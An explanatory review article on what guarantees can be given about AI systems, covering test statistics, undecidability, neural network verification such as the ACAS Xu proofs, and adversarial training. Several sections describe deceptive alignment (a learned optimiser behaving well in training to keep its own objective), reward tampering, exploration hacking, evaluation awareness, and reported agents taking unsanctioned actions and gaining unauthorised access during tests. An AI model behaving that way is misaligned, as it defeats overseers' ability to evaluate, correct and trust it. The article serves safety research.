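# Guarantees about AI systems that may act against their designers' intent

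## What a guarantee claims, and what changes when the system may work against it

In AI safety, a guarantee is a claim that an AI system will or will not do something, stated together with its scope, its strength and the assumptions it rests on. Engineers also give guarantees about bridges, aircraft and reactors, but guarantees about AI systems are harder to give because an AI system, unlike a bridge, might behave differently when it is inspected. Modern AI systems are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers set the weights through training, an automatic procedure that adjusts them little by little until the outputs score well on some measure. Nobody can tell just by reading the finished weights what the system will do in a new situation, and training can produce a system that gains by departing from its designers' wishes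 and by looking well behaved while they check.

Researchers have sought guarantees about such systems through mathematical proofs, deliberate searches for failures, debates between AI systems, and the risk arguments developers publish about their own models. How well any of these can work depends partly on why a trained system would depart from its designers' intent.

### How a trained model comes to depart from its designers' intent

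Developers cannot train a network on "do what we want". They train it on something a computer can calculate, such as a reward, a number that goes up when an output looks good. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, separate the two gaps that result. One lies between the intent and the reward, because people cannot put most of their goals into a formula. The other lies between the reward and the model that training delivers. Learning theory splits this shortfall into a sum:

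excess loss = approximation error + estimation error + optimisation error

Approximation error arises because a finite network cannot represent every function, estimation error because training uses a limited sample of situations, and optimisation error because training stops short of the best weights. None of these terms can be negative, so the model meets its objective exactly only if all of them are zero, which never happens in practice. This is textbook material, but Maier and colleagues also conclude that continued optimisation is liable to end in irreversible loss of control. That conclusion requires further premises, that capable agents tend to preserve themselves and resist correction, which do not follow from the error terms.

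When human raters score a system's answers, the gap between intent and reward already gives the system an incentive to be convincing, because a wrong answer that convinces the rater scores as high as a right one. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities from an international conference, describes a more drastic version called reward tampering, in which a system manipulates the oversight mechanism itself to get a better evaluation. It notes early examples in language models.

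Errors of this sort may still be scattered and aimless, but they become organised if the trained model pursues an objective of its own. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective represented inside it. The definition depends on how a system works, so a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle without searching for anything, is not an optimiser. Training is an optimiser, since it searches through possible weights. The best weights it finds may sometimes encode a second search, which makes the network a learned optimiser (the paper's term is "mesa-optimizer"). The programmers specified the training objective but not the learned one, which is whatever happened to produce good scores.

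Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a program that learns to navigate mazes and earns a point for reaching a door. In all the training mazes the doors are red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn identical scores, and it is impossible to tell from the scores which of the two the program has learned. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, it may navigate expertly to a red object instead of a door. They also offer an analogy to evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes, yet humans pursue other aims and sometimes choose to have no children. They do not expect this analogy to hold up under close scrutiny.

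The maze program would head for the red object even in front of an examiner, who would notice. Deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well in training or testing because this serves a different objective later, is the harder case. Hubinger and colleagues describe it as beginning when a learned optimiser comes to represent both the training objective and the fact that training will modify it if it scores badly, while still having a different objective of its own. Scoring well then protects that objective from being modified.

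The paper illustrates this with a robot on a three-by-three grid. Training rewards the robot for reaching corner A, but its objective is to reach corner B in as many episodes as possible. Training can modify the robot only after the first two of five episodes. If it goes to B during training, the update gives it the objective A, and it will have reached B only once. If it goes to A both times, it keeps its objective and reaches B in all three remaining episodes. Waiting gives the robot more visits to B whenever at least two episodes follow training, and a commercial model may have many millions of conversations after release.

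For this to happen, the system's objective must extend beyond the next update, or it has no reason to give anything up now. It must also have some model of what training selects for, and it must expect the threat of modification to end, either because training stops or because of something it does itself. That expectation need not be true, so a system that wrongly concludes that training is over could stop behaving well in the middle of a test. Hubinger and colleagues presented an argument and a toy example but no experiment, and they treated whether these conditions are possible and whether they are likely as separate questions. Cruder departures have since occurred. In 2026 UK AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, found agents taking unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of a cybersecurity test. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported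 four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to outsiders' systems during tests, though it found no goal beyond the assigned task.

### Four claims that sound alike

A developer who reports good test results may be claiming that no failure was seen, that the model passed a test suite, that failures will be rare in use, or that failure is impossible. In public discussion, people easily move from one claim to the next, but each further claim needs support that the previous one does not provide.

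A report that no failure was seen covers only a certain number of past runs and depends on how failures were detected. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to assessing the harms of medical treatments, advises readers who meet a report of zero adverse events to ask how thorough the detection was, how many patients the researchers followed, and for how long. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) collect similar reports about AI, including OpenAI's statement that its GPT-6 Astra made no attempt to get round an automatic review, and comment that "zero is not a rate". Theyّ took a small open model, Qwen3-8B, and trained it further to compare secret passwords without leaking anything through timing. Two thousand runs typically produced no failure in either the original model or the improved one, so those counts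 could not show whether the extra training had helped. It had, but establishing this took a few hundred thousand runs.

A claim that a model passed a test suite depends on the pass mark and the choice of prompts. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much evidence a clean pass provides. AdvBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. A model that fails once in 1,000 prompts would pass without a single failure 59% of the time, and one that fails once in 10,000 would do so 95% of the time. These figures overstate the test's strength because they treat the prompts as independent, when suite builders often write them as variations on a few templates. If the variants come in groups of 25 and the outcomes within a group are only mildly correlated (a coefficient of 0.1), 520 prompts carry about as much information as 150 independent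 ones. Kaur does not conclude that benchmarks are worthless. Pushing the chance of a misleading pass below 5% takes 299 clean results for a failure that occurs once in 100 prompts, and about 30,000 for one that occurs once in 10,000.

To say that failures will be rare in use is to talk about situations that nobody has tested. It therefore needs an assumption linking the tests to those situations, and without one, as Kaur points out, a clean result puts no upper limit at all on failures in use. The assumption is not a formality. Kaur compared two public benchmarks with 9,089 real queries from users and found that the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. (They may be closer to what real attackers send; there was no public collection of attacks to compare them with.)

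Another difficulty is that users will send far more queries than any tester. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) addresses this by extrapolating from a small test set. It measures how probable a harmful answer to each test prompt is under repeated sampling, then tracks how the largest of these probabilities grows with the number of prompts. It uses the growth from the worst 1% to the worst 0.1% of a set of 1,000 queries to predict the worst 0.001%, the level that 100,000 queries would reach. This can work if the later queries come from the same source as the test set.

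Tests can never prove the claim that failure is impossible, though a single failure refutes it. The unqualified claim is usually false for the text that a language model writes. The same forecasting work found that "jailbreaks", prompts meant to get past a model's safety training, can seem ineffective but still have a small probability of eliciting a harmful answer, which appears if the model is sampled often enough. Credible claims of impossibility tend to cover something narrower than everything a model might write.

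### Average case, worst case, and four kinds of guarantee

An average-case guarantee limits how often a system fails on inputs drawn from a stated distribution, whereas a worst-case guarantee rules out failure on every allowed input, however rare and whoever chose it. A system that fails on one input in a trillion can meet a strict average-case guarantee but not a worst-case one. The difference hardly matters when inputs arrive by chance and each failure does little damage. It matters a great deal when someone is searching for the bad input, or when one failure could do irreparable damage. It also matters when the system itself chooses when to fail, because a low average failure rate doesn't prevent failures at the moments when they do the most harm.

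The strongest kind of guarantee is a proof. In formal verification, mathematicians or programs prove that a system meets a specification, a precise statement of which behaviour or effects are acceptable. Song and colleagues describe the result as a 100% guarantee, given the stated assumptions. Such a proof doesn't depend on the system's motives, because a theorem about all inputs also covers those on which a hostile system would choose to fail. This is one reason *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) favours proof over testing. The guarantee still depends on the specification and the assumptions being right. Systems engineers distinguish verification (did I build the system right?) from validation (did I build the right system?), and a proof that a system meets a bad specification answers only the verification question. Song and colleagues judged in 2025 that such methods could not yet give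 strong assurance about the behaviour of the most capable systems.

A probability bound is a weaker guarantee, of the form "with 95% confidence, the failure rate on inputs drawn in this way is below X". It is by definition an average-case guarantee, the kind that testing can provide.

Other researchers try to prove something about the training process rather than the finished network. The alignment team at UK AISI uses the term "asymptotic guarantee" for a claim that, given enough resources such as good human data, training time and network capacity, training will yield a system that meets some specification. The guarantee holds in the limit of ideal training, so it applies to a real training run only if the run comes close enough to that limit. A model could prevent the run from getting that close by never trying the behaviour that training would reinforce, which is called exploration hacking.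 The team therefore wants separate evidence that training converges, and wrote in 2025 that it was far from being able to base a full safety argument on such guarantees.

Even a successful proof of this kind would usually leave a small error rate, ε. Ordinary learning theory treats the errors as random. If ε were one in a million and people used the system 100 million times a day, it would make 100 errors a day, most of them presumably on unimportant questions. The AISI team worries that a sufficiently advanced model could control where its errors fall. All 100 errors could then fall on the decisions where they matter most, and the theorem would still be true.

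The last kind is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace its formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965; carmakers, hospitals and others took it up later. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) uses a common layout of claims, arguments and evidence. The claim might be that a model cannot help anyone mount a new kind of cyberattack. The evidence might be test results, and the argument has to explain why those results support the claim. Feakins and colleagues criticise one published template for giving no argument to connect a claim of this sort to the evidence.

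More broadly, they think AI developers tend to build the safety case after the system is finished and to base it on not having found anything wrong. Aerospace engineers justify an aircraft by the decisions they made throughout its design, and test flights are one step among many. The criticism is especially strong where a system may work against the tests, because such a system can produce clean results even when something is wrong. A safety case can draw on proofs, probability bounds and results about ideal training, but it then depends on their assumptions too.

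### Ten thousand clean tests

Suppose a developer draws 10,000 test inputs at random from the situations that the system will meet in use, runs the system on each, and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^10,000. That chance is 5% when p is very nearly 3 in 10,000, so a system with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing every test. This is an example of the "rule of three", familiar from drug trials, which puts the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at about 3/n after n trials without a failure.

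At 100 million uses a day, a rate of 3 in 10,000 means 30,000 failures daily. The true number may be far lower, even zero, but the tests do not rule out 30,000. The developer would need about 300 million tests without a failure, or three days' worth of use, to bring the bound down to one failure a day.

Suppose the system can recognise tests, an ability called evaluation awareness, and behaves well whenever it recognises one. It then passes those tests whatever it would do in real use, so each contributes a factor of 1 to the calculation instead of (1 − p). Only the unrecognised tests still count. If there are 100 of them, the chance of a clean run is (1 − p)^100, and the bound rises to about 3%.

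| Tests the system does not recognise | 95% upper bound on the failure rate in use | Daily failures the bound allows |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300,000 |
| 100 | 3% | 3 million |
| 0 | none | all 100 million |

In every row the developer sees the same thing, 10,000 clean results, and has no way to tell from the results which row applies.

The arithmetic is correct, but one of the assumptions behind the original bound failed. The bound assumed that the graders catch every failure, that the tests are independent of one another, and that each test is a random draw from the situations of real use. The third assumption was false. The developer chose the inputs at random, but something about the test setting still let the system recognize most of them as tests. The tests therefore mostly measured how often the system fails when it thinks it is being tested, whereas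 users face the rate at which it fails when it thinks the input is real.

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, proves a limit on how accurately an evaluator who sees only a model's outputs can estimate its risk in use. The theorem concerns two models that give identical answers except on certain inputs, where one of them does harm. Those inputs make up at most a share ε of the test distribution but at least a share δ of real use. L is the difference in average harm between these inputs and the rest, on a scale from 0 to 1. With m random tests, any estimation method has a worst-case expected error of at least (δL/4)(1 − ε)^m. For example, if the dangerous inputs turn up once in 60,000 test draws but make up all of real use, and L is 1, then this error is at least 21 percentage points after 10,000 tests. This is because most batches of 10,000 tests will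 contain none of the dangerous inputs, so the harmless and harmful models will look exactly the same.

None of this requires a scheming system. Srivastava's examples include a self-driving car that was tested on few snowy roads and then sold to someone who lives where such roads are common. But a developer who thinks of snow can test in snow. When a system's behaviour depends on whether it is being tested, the dangerous situation is the one outside the test, and adding more tests that the system can recognise does not cover it. Kaur suggests checking a test's power on a reference model known to have the dangerous capability. That check will overestimate the test's power if the real model reacts to being tested and the reference model does not.

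Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, examined 37 open models and found that 24 could tell tests from ordinary use better than chance. The best scored 0.714 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. That is far short of spotting 9,900 tests out of 10,000, though stronger closed models may do better. Framing a request as a hypothetical also changed behaviour, reducing outright refusals by 5.8 percentage points.

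One remedy is to make tests look more like real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) compared traditional evaluations of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with simulations of its ordinary work. On three measures of evaluation awareness, the rates in the simulations were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use, much closer than the rates in the traditional evaluations. There was some evaluation awareness in real use too, mostly because some users were in fact trying the model out informally or asking for help with school assignments. Similar rates of evaluation awareness make the random-draw assumption more believable for failures that are reasonably common. They provide much less evidence about a model that would misbehave only on rare occasions, because it might still be able to distinguish those occasions from tests.

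## Undecidability, and the proof of an aircraft collision-avoidance network

The strongest argument against guarantees is that they are mathematically impossible, because no procedure can decide whether an AI system is safe. The argument rests on a theorem that the logician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem covers properties of a program's behavior, meaning which outputs it gives for which inputs, but not properties of its text, such as its length. Rice proved that if some programs have a given behavioral property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether it has that property. Computer scientists call such questions undecidable.

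The proof that no perfect safety checker can exist uses the halting problem. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every program and every input, whether the program eventually stops. Suppose that a program counts as unsafe if it prints the word FIRE on some input, and that a checker could always tell whether a program is unsafe. For any program M and input w, we could write a new program that runs M on w with M's output switched off, then prints FIRE if that run finishes. The new program is unsafe exactly when M stops on w, so the checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. The same construction works for other properties if a different behaviour replaces printing FIRE.

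Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, apply the theorem to AI. They assume that people have written down what they want as a "judge" function, which takes an input and an output and returns true or false. Even then, they argue, no verifier can tell for an arbitrary model whether the judge would approve its output on every input. They describe a model that contains a copy of the verifier and runs it on the model's own code. If the verdict is "aligned", the model gives an output that the judge rejects, and if the verdict is "misaligned", it gives only outputs that the judge approves, so the verifier is wrong in both cases. This resembles a deceptively aligned system with advance access to the verifier's verdict, although the argument doesn't require the model to have any objective.

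*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, June 2026) makes a broader case by adding two classical theorems to Rice's. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, any consistent set of axioms that covers arithmetic, and that a computer could list, leaves some true statements without a proof, so some safe systems may have no proof of safety. By Trakhtenbrot's theorem of 1950, no algorithm can list all the logical statements that hold in every finite structure. The finiteness of real computers therefore doesn't help if the verifier has to cover all finite computers at once. Gumbau Mezquita also extends Rice's theorem to systems that rewrite themselves. For some rules of self-modification, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the next rewrite will preserve a safety property.

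### What the theorem leaves open

All these results concern a single procedure that has to be right about every program, but a developer only needs to know about one program and can choose which one to build.

A property that is undecidable for programs in general can still be provable for a particular program. For example, the program "print 0 and stop" never prints FIRE, and anyone can prove this by reading it. Gödel's theorem implies that some true safety claims have no proof in a given system of axioms, but it gives no reason to think the claims developers care about are among them.

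Melo and colleagues stress that the key word in their theorem is "arbitrary", and conclude that engineers can still start from components with proven properties and combine them only in ways that preserve those properties. For example, a developer can add a filter to any model that is sure to finish its computation. The filter runs the judge on each output and substitutes a fixed, approved output whenever the judge rejects the original. The combined system then satisfies the judge on every input, whatever the model outputs. The judge must be something a computer can evaluate, and it can check only finished outputs. A language model might never produce the marker that ends its answer, so the developer has to limit the number of steps, and an agent that calls the model in a loop needs its own limit.

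A checker may also answer "unknown". A checker is sound if its definite answers are always right, and complete if it always gives a definite answer. Rice's theorem rules out a checker that is both sound and complete for all programs, but a sound checker can exist if it is allowed to give up. For example, compilers, which translate programmers' code for the machine, reject some harmless programs because they cannot confirm that they are harmless. A sound checker could not give a definite answer about the contrary model described by Melo and colleagues, because either answer would be false. The developer would then decline to use the model. Whether this approach is practical depends on how many useful systems would also be classed as "unknown".

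Gumbau Mezquita replies to Melo and colleagues by conceding that one fixed, finite system is decidable, but argues that an advanced AI will keep changing itself and that the certificate must hold for whatever it becomes. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that a lasting certificate is possible only for a system that has stopped changing what it computes. This doesn't follow. Suppose a network of fixed size adjusts its own weights every night, and a final step that it cannot alter clips its output to between 0 and 1. The system may compute a different function every day for ever, yet one short proof that the output stays in that range covers every version. Gumbau Mezquita could answer that such a system is no longer general, since the paper defines general intelligence as including unrestricted self-modification. On that definition, the theorem is a good reason not to build systems that rewrite themselves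 without restriction, but it doesn't establish how much capability a developer would lose by restricting them.

Most trained networks are much simpler than arbitrary programs. A feed-forward network performs a fixed number of additions, multiplications and simple non-linear steps, then stops. If its input is L bits long, there are 2^L possible inputs, and a computer could in principle try them all, so questions about the network's input-output behaviour are decidable. Trying every input is impractical, though, because even a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 24,576 bits. A useful verifier therefore has to cover enormous numbers of inputs with one argument.

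### Splitting a small network into cases

The most common non-linear step is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which passes positive numbers through unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Two of them make a tiny network:

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), for x from 0 to 2

Suppose the specification is that y never exceeds 1.2. Interval arithmetic, the method that needs the least computation, tracks only the lowest and highest value at each step. ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 2. Since x − 1 lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(x − 1) lies between 0 and 1. The difference therefore lies between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2. These bounds are correct but don't settle whether y can exceed 1.2, so the result is "unknown". The method doesn't account for the fact that both terms depend on the same x, so the first cannot be 0 while the second is 1. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021)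 warns that methods of this family can make "stupid mistakes due to severe overapproximations", but adds that they work well in practice.

A better method keeps some of the dependence on x. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a version that replaces each bent function with a straight line plus a band of error. Here ReLU(x − 1) always lies between x/2 − 1/2 and x/2. Subtracting it from x leaves y between x/2 and x/2 + 1/2, so y lies between 0 and 1.5, a tighter bound but still not tight enough.

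To finish the proof, the verifier splits the problem into two cases at x = 1, where the second ReLU switches on. Below 1, the second term is zero and y = x. Above 1, both units are on and y = x − (x − 1) = 1. These two cases cover all of the infinitely many values of x, so the true range of y is 0 to 1 and the specification holds.

Each ReLU can be on or off, so n of them have up to 2^n combinations. With 300 units this is about 10^90, too many to check one by one. Many combinations never occur, and a unit that stays on or off throughout the region of interest needs no split (in the example, the first unit is never off). Modern verifiers therefore calculate bounds, split only where the bounds are inconclusive, recalculate them in each part, and discard every part they have settled. How well this works depends on how many units can switch within the region.

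Guy Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so nobody expects a method that is fast in the worst case. Anyone can quickly check a proposed counterexample by running the network on it, but a method that always found one quickly could also be used to quickly solve thousands of other problems that have resisted fast solution for decades. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on a benchmark built from 3-SAT puzzles, in which the task is to find values of true and false that satisfy a list of conditions. Its designer turned each puzzle into a ReLU network that has an input violating its specification exactly when the puzzle has a solution. Four verifiers still solved all 100 puzzles, which had up to 100 variables. NP-completeness means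 that some instances will defeat any known method, but it leaves open whether engineers will meet those instances.

Whoever makes a network may be able to make it harder to verify. Another benchmark in the competition uses a program called Relusplitter, which rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but contains more units that can switch, which makes the proof harder. The two best verifiers still settled all 120 questions in that benchmark, but a deliberately simple one settled only 52. An adversary who shaped the weights could make a sound verifier run out of time, but could not make it certify something false.

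### The aircraft networks

Katz and colleagues tested their verifier, Reluplex, on the 45 networks of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 ReLUs in six layers and about 13,000 weights. It takes five numbers describing the two aircraft's relative position, headings and speeds, and scores five possible advisories: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

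Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard way to solve systems of linear inequalities. It searches for an input that would violate the specification, at first ignoring the requirement that each ReLU's output be correct for its input. It then repairs the mismatches one at a time, and considers a ReLU's "on" and "off" cases separately only when the repairs keep failing. If it exhausts the cases without finding a violation, it has proved that none exists.

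The team wrote ten properties. One requires the score for "clear of conflict" to stay below a fixed threshold when the other aircraft is far away and much slower. A second requires that "clear of conflict" never be the worst of the five options in those same situations. A third forbids the advisory "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. These properties cover whole regions of flight situations, so no number of simulated flights could prove them. In the original experiments, the checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

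The properties have since become a standard benchmark. Four apply to all 45 networks and six to a single network each, which makes 186 cases to check. Ladner and colleagues report that three of the 13 verifiers entered in 2026 resolved every case within the limit of 116 seconds per case, proving the property in 139 and finding a counterexample in 47. The threshold property held on all 45 networks. The requirement that "clear of conflict" never be the worst option failed on 39.

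A counterexample here is a flight situation in which the other aircraft is distant and slow, yet the network prefers every turn to flying on. This seems more likely to cause a needless manoeuvre than a collision, but it gives the engineers a specific case to examine. The proofs assume that the five input numbers are accurate, and they cover only one advisory at a time. None of the ten properties is that the aircraft do not collide, which also depends on how both aircraft move after the advisory.

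### What verifiers can handle in 2026

The field is growing quickly. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) reported eight teams and 25 benchmarks in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*; the 2026 competition had 13 verifiers and 30 benchmarks. The table shows selected results for the 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, which combines bounds and splitting on graphics processors.

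| Networks | Weights | What the verifier must establish | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Ten properties over regions of flight situations | 139 proofs, 47 counterexamples, out of 186 |
| Safety certificates for control systems | 1,000 to 4,000 | Two conditions hold in every state within set bounds | 6 proofs, 6 counterexamples, out of 12 |
| VGGNet16, an image classifier | 138 million | Small changes to a given image do not alter its label | 18 proofs out of 18 |
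| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | The same, with each colour value changing by at most 1/255 | 123 proofs out of 200 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Every point in a box around a group of paraphrases gets the right label | 418 proofs, 662 counterexamples, out of 1,080 |

A network's number of weights is a poor guide to how useful the proofs about it are. VGGNet16 is about 10,000 times as large as an ACAS Xu network, but the 18 theorems about it cover only tiny neighbourhoods of particular images, which include almost none of the pictures a camera might take. The proofs that cover every situation a system could encounter, such as those for the control systems, are about networks with a few thousand weights and two to six inputs.

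Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, with some loss of accuracy. On a collection of small photographs in ten classes, one network trained this way labelled 83.5% of test images correctly, and a verifier could prove for 66.0% of the test images that the label would stay correct if every colour value changed by up to 2/255 of its range. A network of the same design was trained for changes of up to 8/255, which are still barely visible to people. It labelled 57.2% correctly, and the verifier could prove that the label would stay correct under changes of that size for 35.5%.

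Verifiers are programs and contain mistakes. The competition's table of wrong answers, which also counts missing counterexamples, lists 94 for NeuralSAT and one for α,β-CROWN. It lists none for Vibecheck, which came second overall and was written in two months, mostly with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. But a false proof is hard to notice unless someone knows the right answer. The verifier ACT, tenth in the main ranking, reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer questions, while the winner reported 123. That benchmark's designers had removed most questions with counterexamples, so it was unlikely to expose any false proofs. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require verifiers to output a proof that a separate program can check.

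A theorem about a network may also fail to hold when the network runs on a computer. Many verifiers use a model with exact real arithmetic, whereas computers round every result, and the rounding can depend on the order of the operations. For inputs very close to the boundary of a specification, the same network can satisfy the specification on one machine and violate it on another.

### Transformers and language models

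Language models take in sequences of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly all these models are transformers, in which each position in the text draws on information from other positions through a mechanism called attention. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, studied a simplified class in which each position attends to exactly one other position, the one with the highest score, instead of a weighted mixture. They asked how hard it is to tell whether such a transformer accepts any input. If "accepts" stands for "does something forbidden", they were asking how hard it is to tell whether the model can ever do something forbidden, which is about the simplest safety question one could ask.

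They proved that the problem is EXPSPACE-complete, which means that the memory needed can grow exponentially with the size of the transformer. Under standard assumptions, the running time grows doubly exponentially. The problem is this hard because even a small transformer can behave in very complicated ways. A transformer whose size grows only moderately with N can count to 2^(2^N), a number with 309 digits when N is 10. The shortest input it accepts may be correspondingly long, so checking that it rejects every short input does not show that it rejects all inputs.

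No real model could read an input of that length, so these worst cases do not arise for a product with a fixed maximum input length. Verification is still infeasible if the verifier treats the model as a black box. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with their length, and that such a verifier may have to try every one. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 prompts of ten tokens. The paper concludes that verification is practical only if the inputs have a structure that lets one argument cover many of them.

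Verifiers that analyse the inside of a language model have made limited progress so far. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) analyses GPT-2, a model from 2019 with 124 million weights, and proves bounds on where attention goes in the first two of its twelve layers. For one type of question about the second layer, its method certified 47.9% of cases when the numbers representing the input change by up to 0.001, while an established method certified 0.2%. This is progress on attention, but the bounds do not yet cover what GPT-2 will write, and current models are vastly larger.

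### How much the hardness results prove

Some authors draw sweeping conclusions from such theorems. *The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) argues that verifying a policy's safety is coNP-complete, the counterpart of NP-complete, for systems flexible enough to represent any yes-or-no function on a given set of inputs. It also calls a "safety-critical AI system" a logical impossibility, arguing that safety engineering requires a full list of the ways to fail and that people use AI precisely where they cannot write such a list. The ACAS Xu networks are a counterexample, unless one defines AI to exclude them. Their engineers listed some of the ways the networks could fail, and a verifier ruled out many of those.

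In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (November 2026), Großmann argues more carefully that alignment has no well-defined target, that nobody can guarantee it in general even for a fixed target, and that individually aligned systems could still combine into a harmful society. Großmann bases the second claim partly on the undecidability of program properties and the NP and EXPSPACE results, and partly on failures of monitoring and training. Großmann acknowledges that the complexity results concern the worst case and do not show that every restricted system is hard to verify.

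Melo and colleagues had already made the best reply, which is that developers do not have to certify arbitrary systems because they can choose to build from ones they can prove things about. The ACAS Xu benchmark supports this, since its questions belong to an NP-complete class and verifiers now answer all of them in under two minutes each. Großmann considers a similar proposal, to combine a verifier with a model of the world, and objects that its guarantees would depend on that model and on the specification. This is true, and for open-ended systems it is a more serious difficulty than computational complexity, but people can examine and improve the assumptions of a proof. The complexity results justify giving up on a universal certifier, but not the word "solvable" in the paper's title, if solving the problem for a well-chosen class of systems would be enough.

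### No formula for "do not deceive"

A verifier needs a specification in a definite form, usually a region of inputs and a condition on the outputs, such as "If the other aircraft is in this region, the first score is below this number." The instruction "Do not deceive" lacks this form, so a verifier can't check it as written.

Suppose an AI system reads a file and wrongly reports that it is empty. The system may have misread the file, or it may have registered the contents and deceived the user to serve some objective. The input and output are identical in both cases, so no formula over inputs and outputs can separate them. A specification of deception would have to refer to the system's internal state, and that requires knowing which internal numbers represent what the system takes to be true. Researchers who calculate failure rates from a network's weights also depend on understanding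 how it works internally. There is no formula for "do no harm" either, because harm happens in the world and specifying it requires a model of the world. The Guaranteed Safe AI proposals start with such a model.

Researchers sometimes use examples instead of a definition. One sentence classifier in the 2026 competition has to recognise when a user asks whether a chatbot is human, so that the chatbot can answer truthfully. Its designers generated variations on such questions, converted each into a point given by 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box that contained all the points. The classifier meets the specification if it gives the right label everywhere in the box. Some points in the box may not correspond to any sentence, and a new way of asking the question may fall outside it. The proof does not cover the language model that converts sentences into numbers.

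Parts of the problem can be written as formulas. The competition's new specification language allows statements about several runs of the same network, so a specification could require that a model's answer stay the same whether or not a particular sign of testing appears in the input. Meeting that requirement would rule out one way of behaving well only under inspection. But it would cover only the signs that someone had listed, and a model may recognise tests by other signs.

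Another option is to train a second network to detect deception and use its output as the specification. The theorem would then be that the detector never flags anything the first network produces. Even if this held for every possible input, the first network could still produce lies that the detector misses.

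## Searching for failures and training them away

People can often recognise unacceptable behaviour even when they cannot write a formula for it. In February 2018, Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, proposed using this ability in adversarial training. A second system, the adversary, searches for inputs on which the model behaves in a way its overseer would call catastrophic. The developer trains the model to behave better on those inputs, and the process repeats until the adversary finds no more.

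Christiano wanted to exclude failures in which a model remains competent but works towards an unintended goal, and thought it neither necessary nor possible to rule out simple poor performance in unfamiliar situations. In January 2019 Christiano restated the target as "acceptable" behaviour. Under a suitable definition of "acceptable", a model that always behaves acceptably and earns a high reward on average must be good enough for us, and requiring acceptable behaviour must not make a hard problem much harder. Honest mistakes are acceptable, and so is doing nothing of interest.

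The obvious weakness is that the adversary will probably miss some failures. Christiano imagined that finding the Nth failure takes 2^N seconds. A year-long search would then find about two dozen failures, and about ten more would appear if real-world use put the system through a thousand times as much.

### The injury experiment

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, tried the method on a task that Christiano had suggested. A language model read three sentences of a story and wrote a fourth, in which no character was supposed to be injured. The team left the language model unchanged and trained a separate classifier, with 304 million weights, to score each proposed sentence for injury. The system discarded any sentence that scored above a threshold. The team used injury as a stand-in for catastrophe because most people can recognise an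 injury, so they could pay contractors to label examples.

The attacks came in three rounds. Contractors first wrote injurious passages that the classifier labeled safe. The language model GPT-3 then paraphrased these passages, and the team kept the paraphrases that the classifier also labeled safe. Finally, contractors edited passages with a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements that would lower the classifier's score. These rounds added about 19,000 training examples.

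| | Before adversarial training | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Average time for a contractor to find a failure, without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| The same, with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Injuries missed in a random sample of 100,033 passages | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |

The random sample could not show any effect of the training, because the classifier already missed almost nothing there. That low rate came mostly from a very strict threshold, which also rejected about a quarter of the harmless passages. Those rejections did little harm, since a story can continue in many ways and the writer could propose another sentence. Yet even though the classifier let through only one injury in every 50,000 random passages, a contractor trying to find a failure still needed less than an hour.

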